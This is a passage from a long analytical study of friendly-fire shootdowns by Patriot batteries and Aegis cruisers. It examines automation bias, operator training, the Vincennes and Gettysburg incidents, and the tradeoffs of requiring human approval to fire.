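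Counting interceptors gives a somewhat lower rate. White House budget chief Mitchell Daniels said the United States fired 22 Patriot missiles in the war, according to NBC News. The battery that hit the Tornado fired one, according to The Cove, and the system fired two at White's jet. Those three missiles are about 14% of the total.

Eleven engagements are too few for the 18% fratricide rate to be a precise estimate of how Patriot would perform in another war. Even if the engagements were independent and conditions stayed the same, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. If Alpha Battery had obeyed the order to launch and hit the second F/A-18, fratricides would have made up three of 12 engagements, or 25%. These rates are per engagement, and the risk to a friendly flight was much lower, at about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties.

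## Supervising a system that fires unless stopped

Once the launchers were ready to fire on April 2, 2003, the F/A-18 was safe only if somebody noticed the mistake and stopped the engagement. In automatic mode, operators have to catch such mistakes, and decades of research suggest that people do this badly.

### What is left for the operator

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind the ten-level scale of automation, listed five things a supervisor of an automatic system still does: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the result. A Patriot crew can plan and adjust settings before a fight and learn from it afterward, but during an engagement the crew can only monitor and intervene.

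To stop a bad shot, an operator has to be alert when the false track appears, know enough about the airspace to doubt it, and act before the interceptor arrives. If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the operator would stop only about half of the bad shots.

Hawley and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to engineers automating whatever a machine can do and leaving people the rest, which may not form a coherent job. The machine handles routine actions and applies familiar rules, so the operator's judgment matters most in situations no rule covers. Handling those situations takes a good understanding of the system and time to think, but an air-defense crew has very little time.

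### Staying alert

In 2004, Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to help find out how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied a similar problem in the 1940s, after radar operators on anti-submarine patrols had missed signals. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps. They had to report when it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did twelve times each half hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Later research cited by Hawley and colleagues likewise found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens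 on it.

Mackworth's volunteers had 24 signals an hour to detect. If all 62 coalition batteries had kept watch for the whole 720-hour air campaign, they would have engaged one real missile for every 5,000 battery-hours. Adding 200 false missile tracks would raise the rate to one event every nine days per battery.

The comparison is imperfect because Patriot's software finds the missile tracks and alerts the crew. Boredom is more likely to affect what an operator knows before the alert, such as which friendly jets are returning. That fits the F/A-18 case, in which CNA found that the operator had not been monitoring the available information. It fits the Tornado case less well, because that crew was already watching for missiles when the false label appeared.

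### Keeping an independent picture

An operator can catch a wrong label only by knowing something that contradicts it. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which consists of seeing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A Patriot operator has to build it mostly from a display of data that the software has already interpreted.

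In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people check a machine's advice when they can. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to report six problems. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and students followed them about 65% of the time.

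If a Patriot crew accepted false missile reports at that rate, it would stop only about a third of the resulting shots. Students in a simulator are a poor basis for a precise estimate, but they had the advantage of knowing that their gauges were accurate. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable source to check the system against.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites evidence that the more reliable an automatic system is, the more harm it does when it fails, because its users have stopped checking it. The paper also cites a finding that people can work with an imperfect aid if they know how it fails, but that an aid less than about 75% reliable is worse than none.

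Patriot could be on both sides of that threshold at once. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. After weeks of watching it label 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, an operator would have good reason to trust it. But with nine real missiles in the campaign, only 18% of its missile alarms would be correct, and those are the alarms that could lead to a launch.

### Stepping in within seconds

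People who watch a machine do a job take longer to spot a problem and take over than people who do the job themselves. They also get out of practice. Simulators help, but instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about, and crews who train on a known fault may learn to recognize it without getting better at handling unfamiliar ones.

Automation can also weaken teamwork, because people who have less to do together talk less. Regular conversation tends to close gaps in knowledge like the one in the F/A-18 case, where the tactical director did not know what mode the batteries were in.

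Hawley puts the time for the Tornado decision at less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry's figure of about one minute is more credible because it comes from the official investigation of that incident. A minute might be long enough for a crew to ask a neighboring battery what it sees, while an operator who starts with no doubts about the track is unlikely to develop any in ten seconds.

### Aircraft identification experiments

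Two recent studies come closer to air defense than flight-simulator studies do. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Someone who gives up a correct answer because the algorithm disagrees shows automation bias, while someone who rejects its correct advice shows algorithm aversion. The human analyst serves as a comparison because some people will defer to any adviser.

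People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected reliance. The study measured familiarity with AI in general, not with a weapon that the participants had trained on, so it does not establish that the Patriot crews of 2003 knew just enough to be overconfident.

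In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with future officers. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Earlier research suggested that officers might rely too much on machines because they need to act quickly, or that their training might make them more careful. The cadets were less biased than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

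Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel in the first study because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform the identification task differently. The cadets did perform differently, so results from the public may exaggerate automation bias among soldiers.

Cadets are a fairly good match for the most junior Patriot officers because they graduate as second lieutenants, the rank of the officer who decided to fire at the Tornado. But West Point teaches its cadets about the limits of AI, whereas the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system. Training may therefore explain both the cadets' caution and the crews' trust, although the study could not isolate the effect of training. The 45% of invited cadets who volunteered may also have been more interested in the subject than their classmates.

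The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to test vigilance, and no lives depended on the answers. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A Patriot operator usually sees the software's label first, so the experiment may understate how strongly that label shapes an operator's judgment.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane's question led to the Army Research Laboratory's Patriot Vigilance project. He was worried about what he called operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In the summer and fall of 2004, Hawley's team read the reports of the official boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. The team briefed Vane that October.

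Vane wanted to know how the air-defense branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. So instead of reconstructing them again, the team drew a causal model that began years before the war.

The model starts with what the team called "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated functions without working out what the operators would still have to do, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Later upgrades did not fully fix this, and operator training and procedures did not cover it, so crews could keep believing the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

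Training made this worse. The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and move a battery, as a routine to perform correctly. An Army board of inquiry criticized the "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries and at battalion headquarters. The model's last step is automation bias, in which crews monitored the system poorly and did what it recommended.

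The team had access to classified findings, so its account is unusually well informed. The separate British inquiry also criticized the training and the instruction to trust the system. But the team worked backward from two failures, so the model cannot show how much each cause contributed. A stronger design would also have examined crews that saw false missile tracks and held their fire. Hawley had warned about this kind of failure since 1992, so he was not a neutral investigator.

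### Training and crew assignment before the war

For their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues asked experts how long it took to qualify to operate a Patriot console and compared the answers with qualification times for two similar jobs. A tactical control officer supervises a battery's engagements from one console, and a tactical control assistant works at the other.

| Position | Preparation | Time to qualify |
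|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About four months of Patriot courses, then as little as four months on the job | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | Nearly five months of courses, more than half on maintenance, then as little as four months on the job | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | Courses alternating with time in a unit, starting as an assistant | At least 31 months |
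| US air traffic controller for traffic between airports | Four months at an academy, then two to three years as an apprentice | 28 to 40 months |

These are estimates from 2004 and 2005, not records of the crews who fought in 2003. They are probably a fair guide to prewar practice, since Hawley reports that the Army reduced operator training and crew experience after the 1991 war.

A new assistant took 19 weeks of courses, with less than ten weeks on fighting the air battle. Before going on alert, an Israeli officer had to work as an assistant, then spend a further year in a junior officer's role and pass another tactics course. Failing a periodic exam meant immediate removal from alert duty. The report cites a rule of thumb that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. That figure is rough, but eight or nine months is well short of it.

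More hours of the same drills would not have solved the problem. A trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle, in the report's words. Trainees spent much of their unit training in what the researchers called free play, running scenarios without an expert to explain why a decision was good or bad. A crew that fired at a friendly aircraft in such an exercise might never learn what it had missed.

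### A fully automatic system with people in the room

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley complains that this can mean little more than a "warm body" at the console. The 2006 report sets a higher standard, which requires the crew to decide whether to fire by conscious reasoning and not simply accept the system's recommendation.

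The claim is easier to test when stated in terms of two probabilities: a, the chance that the crew stops a shot at a false track, and b, the chance that it stops a shot at a real missile. The crew is telling false tracks from real missiles only if a is greater than b. If both are zero, the system is fully automatic in practice. If the crew stops shots at random, a and b are equal, and when most tracks are real missiles, it stops more shots at real missiles than at false tracks.

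By this test, Hawley's claim is too strong for the 2003 war as a whole. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, and the batteries fired at very few of them. Some tracks probably disappeared or threatened nothing important, and launchers on standby could not fire. But at least two crews, from the same army as the crews that fired, doubted the missile symbols they saw and held their fire. Alpha Battery's officers did so despite an order to launch.

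Alpha Battery also had more time. The claim holds up better for Echo Battery, which fired before anyone could open the display with the flight data. Even an expert crew might have failed there, so whether human control was real did not depend on training alone. Hawley nearly says this too, admitting to no longer being sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system.

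### Three explanations of the failures

In his theory of normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even if everyone is careful. The parts of such systems interact in ways that nobody fully foresees, and one event leads to the next too fast for people to step in.

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more optimistic. Their examples include aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centers, where people run dangerous systems with few disasters. They credit habits such as learning from small failures, deferring to those with the most expertise, and staying wary when all seems well.

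In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both theories start too late, after the military has received the equipment. He blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which officials fix the requirements first and operators try the software near the end, when major changes are too expensive.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it in 2003 | Evidence against it |
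|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | New combinations of events that nobody could have planned for | Several systems and procedures combined to cause the F/A-18 loss | Tests had already revealed the kind of error behind the Tornado loss |
| High-reliability organizations | Failures where training and safety habits are poor, and fewer where they are good | Rote drills, inexperienced crews and unshared warnings | Some decisions left even a good crew almost no time |
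| Software development | Flaws that date from the design stage and that operators could have exposed early | Broad missile criteria and few ways to influence an automatic engagement | The Army knew about some of the flaws and used the system anyway |

The theories differ most clearly on whether anyone could have foreseen the accidents. The Tornado shootdown was foreseeable. Ding cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown Patriot misidentifying aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. Concern about the operators also predated the war. The Army's behavioral research institute had published *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) nine years earlier.

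Hawley nevertheless calls the shootdowns normal accidents, reasoning that experts can predict the kinds of errors that will occur but not when or how often. That is a sensible view of risk, but it stretches normal accident theory. If an accident counts as normal even when people predicted its cause, we can no longer use the theory to distinguish unforeseeable failures from neglected ones.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better. Probable radar interference, an unidentified friendly jet, automatic fire at ballistic missiles and a recent practice of keeping launchers on standby combined within seconds. But the surprise was partly avoidable, because a high-reliability organization would have passed on the prewar warning about false tracks from Jordan.

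Perrow's theory also points to a dilemma over who should be in charge, because fast-moving systems seem to need central control while complex ones need decisions by people close to the problem. The Patriot cases show the dangers of both. The battery that fired at the Tornado acted on its own without a wider view of the airspace, and the order that led to the F/A-18 launch came from a headquarters that was not considering the batteries' mode.

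Sources also disagree about whether better crews would have helped. Ding doubts that experience would have reduced the risk much, because operators had so little time and information. This argument is persuasive for Echo Battery but not for every case. Alpha Battery's officers had time to examine the data, and according to the British board, waiting would probably have corrected the Tornado's label. Better-trained crews might have known when waiting was worth the risk.

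Ding is most convincing in tracing the flaws to the system's design. Its broad classification criteria and nearly all-or-none automatic mode were design choices that operators could not undo, however alert they were. Hawley adds that the Army assumed operators would compensate for known classification errors but never tested whether they could.

The clearest example of Ding's argument comes from the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software built up over a long period of continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system so long without restarting it. Closer contact with the crews could have corrected that assumption.

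Too little contact with operators was only part of the problem in 2003. The Army had originally advised against automatic mode, which suggests that someone had listened to the early criticism. It later reversed that guidance, shortened the training and told crews to trust the system. Contractors may have introduced the flaws, but the Army's decisions made them much more dangerous, which favors the high-reliability explanation.

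Army rules also helped known problems persist. When a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the program manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. If the test exposed poor training instead, the evaluator could inform the responsible commands but could not require a plan from them. Labeling a problem as a training issue therefore made it easier to field the system without fixing the problem.

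The evidence for Ding's wider theory is thinner than the evidence for particular design flaws in Patriot. Ding studied three accidents involving software developed by the waterfall method and one success with a more flexible method, the flight-planning software that the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Engineers worked with users to fix an outage in that software within 12 hours, but scheduling flights is very different from deciding in seconds whether to fire. The waterfall method also produced the software used in Patriot's nine successful missile engagements, so the method alone cannot explain why some engagements went wrong.

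Comparing crews with different training on the same software would better separate the effects of design from those of organization. Israel's Patriot crews, with more than three times as much preparation as American crews, offer a possible comparison. If they fired at friendly aircraft less often in similarly crowded skies, that would suggest that training and crew assignment contributed more to the American failures than the software did.

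## Misidentification when the crew makes the decision

Requiring a person to approve every shot is one remedy if people are bad at stopping a shot that a machine has already started, but the Tornado shootdown counts against it because the Patriot crew very probably approved the launch. Two shootdowns by Aegis cruisers are further tests of this remedy. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own jets in 2024. Investigators attributed each decision to the ship's captain.

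### USS Vincennes: the recorded flight and the remembered one

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, Iran, for Dubai on July 3, 1988. The cruiser Vincennes was near its route, fighting Iranian gunboats. Two of the ship's missiles hit the Airbus about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, killing all 290 people on board.

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes recorded the radar and IFF data and many of the operators' button presses, but not those of the captain and his senior advisers.

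| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude 15 nautical miles (28 km) away | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet, according to one operator |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 6,000 to 8,000 feet, according to several operators |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF replies | Only Mode 3, code 6760, which the control tower had assigned | Mode 2, code 1100, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
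| Flight path | Inside its airway, about 3.4 miles from the center line | Turning toward an attack position |

The F-14 label probably came from the way one console handled IFF replies. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the supervisor's display accepted IFF replies only from a small area that did not move with the track. That area stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew several miles away.

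Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the display may have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Other sailors thought they had heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14, but the staff there denied making the report. The main Aegis computer never attached the military code to the airliner, but an operator soon tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens.

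The label replaced "unknown assumed enemy", which standing orders told ships to apply to every track from Iran. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the track appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

An airliner was still the more likely explanation. Fogarty lists ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, at six different departure times, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day over the previous eight days. Other fighters used the field too, but at early June's rate they added only about two patrols a day. US ships' recent experience, however, suggested a military aircraft, because 125 of the 150 radio challenges they had issued in the previous month went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

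### The descent that did not happen

Shortly before the launch, a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude. It was still climbing, and Fogarty could not fully explain the error.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure the aircraft was an F-14, and an attacking F-14 would probably descend.

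Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers on the display. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the coordinator had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which fits this explanation well. Ranges of 15, 14 and 13 miles, heard as thousands of feet, would give exactly that rate.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a third explanation. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, then adopted 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides was using for it. The old number went to a distant US Navy jet. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

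Fogarty found that 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once, but someone could still have asked about the old number. His timeline shows that about two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then assigned to a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots. The mix-up is therefore plausible, though it would not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent.

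Some witnesses may also have been remembering the wrong moment. One sailor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

The crew's radio warnings contradicted the reports of a descent. The altitudes in the warnings, taken from the Aegis data, rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 over about three minutes. But the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. His main air-defense adviser had the correct figure on a smaller display but did not check it, because he trusted the people making the reports.

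Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. Crowe also said the false report came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, when he already had permission to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist thought the last report of rapid descent might have been pivotal.

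Crist's view is more persuasive. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and they had agreed, provided he warned it first. At 20 miles he held fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He was evidently still deciding when the false reports arrived.

Crowe had repeated the crew's mistake in his first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said the airliner was diving, was at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, and was outside its normal corridor. The tapes showed that all three points were wrong. Investigators of the 2003 F/A-18 loss had no such recordings from the Patriot battalion.

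### How Vincennes fired

Before Rogers turned the firing key, the officer coordinating air defense had repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and a missile operator had asked more than 20 times for a guidance radar that nobody had yet authorized. Rogers turned the key at 6:54:05 GMT. An operator pressed the button authorizing the launch 14 seconds later, and the first missile left three seconds after that. The Navy blacked out part of the investigation's section on the ship's doctrine settings, but given this sequence there is little doubt that people fired the missiles step by step.

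The crew had 38 seconds to reconsider after the key turned, including the 21 seconds the first missile took to reach the airliner. In the 2003 F/A-18 case, less than ten seconds passed between launch and impact. The extra time did not help because nobody who could have stopped the shot doubted it.

Two people came close to correcting the mistake earlier. An officer on Vincennes stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft harmless. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, he thought it was an airliner but did not report this because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture. His deference to the more advanced system resembles automation bias, except that the Vincennes crew misidentified the aircraft even though the Aegis data supported his view.

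Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Whether an automatic mode would have fired on the airliner depends on its rules. A rule against low-flying cruise missiles would not have applied to an aircraft at nearly 4,000 m, but a rule to fire at any approaching "assumed enemy" within ten miles would have destroyed it. This would have happened even without the F-14 report, because the aircraft had already been labeled an "assumed enemy" under the standing orders.

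The airliner's pilots also had few ways to show that they were not a threat. The ship's crew addressed its warnings on the military distress frequency to a fighter, and Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. The crew treated the lack of an answer as a sign of hostile intent, much as Patriot's software treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile.

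### USS Gettysburg: two jets taken for cruise missiles

In December 2024, Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook two F/A-18F Super Hornets, which were returning to the carrier, for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship fired one interceptor at each jet. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived, and the second jet escaped.

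The times below are in GMT and come from the Air Force Times account of the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025. It was already December 22 in the Red Sea when the ship fired.

| Time on December 21 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches attacks on the Houthis. |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the network that shares positions and identities among ships and aircraft, is down. |
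| Later that evening | Jets defending the ships start returning. Observers on Gettysburg believe that all friendly aircraft have already landed. |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at two jets and targets a third without firing. Someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." |
| Until about 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire. |

According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch was changing in the combat information center just before the shots, and a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The radar on the E-2D aircraft helping to monitor the airspace also malfunctioned.

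Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Sailors described replies that were out of date, did not appear or were not matched to other data, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on duty did not know the system was malfunctioning.

That gap in their knowledge mattered because the fault made a missing reply much weaker evidence of a missile. In the earlier example, 5% of friendly aircraft did not reply, so silence was 20 times as likely from a missile. If the ship's own equipment also loses half of the valid replies, about 53% of friendly jets appear silent, and silence is less than twice as likely from a missile. A crew unaware of the fault would give silence more than ten times the weight it deserved.

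The investigators listed IFF and Link 16 problems among the circumstances of the shootdown, so The Aviationist's report that no mechanical failures contributed can be true only in a narrow sense. A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct Aegis deficiencies, though that figure appears to cover more than the faults involved in this shootdown.

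Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* gives a more detailed but unofficial account. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it from unnamed sources before the Navy released its findings. According to Eyer, the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile launch, and a valid reply blocks the shot. But he says the software sometimes failed to pass on these replies, so the same fault that hid a jet's identity could also disable the last safeguard.

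Eyer also says that one operator had received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and that another had recognized the jet from its radar emissions. The second operator reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the system. Neither operator spoke up forcefully enough to stop the engagement.

The official findings are consistent with these details but don't confirm them. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, too little training with the strike group, and poor cohesion within it. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. According to The Aviationist, a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown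 the crew that the jets were friendly.

### The missing cease-fire order

The five minutes without a cease-fire order probably did not affect the first jet, because the interceptor was already in flight before anyone outside the ship had reason to object. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, which came about a minute later. The ship did not fire at the third jet.

Air Force Times writes that nobody gave orders in those minutes, while TWZ reports that the ship's crew missed or ignored calls to cease fire. Both could be right if the people who recognized the mistake lacked the authority to stop the shooting, and the battle watch captain, who had it, did not use it. Eyer's account supports this, since he says at least one person on the carrier announced over the air-defense circuit that the jet was friendly but did not persist.

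The second jet's pilot tried to outrun the interceptor using afterburner, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated before impact, so it is unclear whether the maneuver saved the jet.

### Who authorized Gettysburg's shots

The investigators held Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire. Neither the Navy's summary nor the accounts in Air Force Times and TWZ name the Aegis mode in use, and the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions. The published phrase "decision to engage" does not establish the mode. It most naturally means that the captain ordered a shot at a particular track, but it could also refer to the captain's decision to activate a doctrine statement that fires automatically. The third jet's escape does not establish the mode either, since the crew could have withheld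 approval or stopped an automatic engagement.

The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy "relieved" him, a word naval officers use for routine handovers as well as dismissals. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes a routine handover, almost two years after Hodges took command. The Navy has not published individual punishments. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes a senior official who said only that they could range from losing a watch qualification to procedures under military law.

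Investigators called the Gettysburg decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", whereas Fogarty called Rogers's decision prudent. This is partly because they applied different standards. Fogarty asked what was reasonable given the information Rogers had and used, while the Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to the captain. Rogers would have been judged more harshly by that stricter standard, because his ship's computers had the correct altitude and IFF code throughout. Gettysburg's captain had the harder technical problem, since his ship's equipment was faulty.

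### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Kuwaiti defenses shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, in the opening weeks of the US-led war with Iran. Press reports attribute the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot rather than a surface-to-air battery. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, counts all three losses as friendly fire. Without an official finding on what the pilot saw or who gave permission to fire, it is hard to tell what caused the mistake.

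If the press reports are right, the case does bear on the argument that requiring human approval for each target limits repeated errors. It limits them only if the person reconsiders each time. A pilot who believes a group of aircraft is hostile may approve three wrong shots in a row. The crew of Gettysburg fired at a second friendly jet about a minute after the first.

*Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the US lost an F-16 near the strait to what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Pentagon is dropping the term "friendly fire", according to i24NEWS's *US confirms F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz by another US jet* (2026).

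### Errors that recur whoever fires

The two Aegis cases and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 have much in common, although only the F/A-18 loss near Karbala clearly involved an automatic launch.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew expected | Iraqi ballistic missiles | Missiles with chemical warheads | An Iranian air attack around July 4 | More Houthi missiles and drones |
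| Why identification failed | The jet's transponder did not reply | Patriot listed the jet as unknown | The crew linked another aircraft's code to the airliner | The ship's IFF and data link were unreliable |
| Who had better information | Possibly the battalion, which the battery could not reach directly | The crew of an E-3C radar aircraft | The captain of USS Sides | People on the carrier |
| Did someone choose to fire at this target? | Very probably | Probably not | Yes | Probably |

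Bad identification data, the expectation of an attack and poor communication can therefore mislead a person as well as a machine. Self-defense rules also played a part in 1988 and 2003. US rules in the Gulf required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Once Rogers believed the aircraft was about to attack, he no longer had to establish whose it was. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado was in the same position.

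Agreement among several people was also weaker evidence than it seemed. On Vincennes, three sailors supported the coordinator's belief that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. The two Patriot batteries near Karbala similarly reinforced each other's mistake.

Other errors do depend on automatic fire. In 2003 the tactical director caused a launch by ordering the launchers to ready, without deciding to shoot. That could not have happened on Vincennes, where sailors had to authorize a guidance radar, select a missile and approve the launch. Requiring approval also prevents a launch at a false track while nobody is paying attention. It gives the crew time to look again, although the crew of Vincennes did not use that time.

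These cases cannot show which arrangement is safer overall. Nobody has published how many engagements crews carried out in each mode, and a list of shootdowns leaves out the occasions when a person correctly refused to fire.

A simple calculation makes the tradeoff clearer. Suppose that an automatic system would fire at F friendly aircraft or false tracks over a campaign, that a crew asked to approve each shot would stop a share a of those errors, and that the crew would add H mistakes of its own. The number of wrong shots with human approval is then

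(1 − a) × F + H

Crew approval reduces the number of wrong shots only if the crew adds fewer than it prevents (H < a × F). If the software would have made four wrong shots and the crew catches half of them, approval is still an improvement if the crew adds one wrong shot, but not if it adds two. In the Tornado case, the crew failed to catch the software's error. The Vincennes error counts toward H because the crew introduced an identity and a descent that were not in the system's track data.

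Both terms depend on whether someone checks the underlying data before the crew fires. Alpha Battery's officers did so in 2003, but the captain's adviser on Vincennes did not.

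## What was changed in Patriot after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to decide when to fire. Fixes to software, training, identification and communications came more slowly, over the next two decades. Most of the public evidence on whether these fixes worked comes from test reports whose details remain secret.

### Taking away the right to fire

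Army Patriot units work under the Air Force's operational control. According to Hawley, the new rule required a battery to get specific authorization from the Air Force controlling authority before engaging, even in self-defense. The rule addressed the hurried self-defense decisions behind both shootdowns.

Patriot fired no more missiles during the war, so it did not shoot down a third friendly aircraft. Hawley objects that the rule requiring permission to fire effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often lands before anyone can request permission and get an answer. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

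The rule's drawback would have been clearer if it had applied from the first day. Suppose it had prevented both shootdowns, but one request in three had been answered too late. Three of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged would have got through. They might have hit empty desert or, like the Scud at Dhahran in 1991, a barracks.

Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. This seems inconsistent with the Army's December 2020 manual, which favors delegating engagement authority to the lowest possible level and leaves every commander the right of self-defense. The restrictions may have eased between 2017 and 2020, or the orders in a particular theater may be stricter than the manual.

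### More control for the operator

The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, and thought that giving operators more control would require new software, displays and training.

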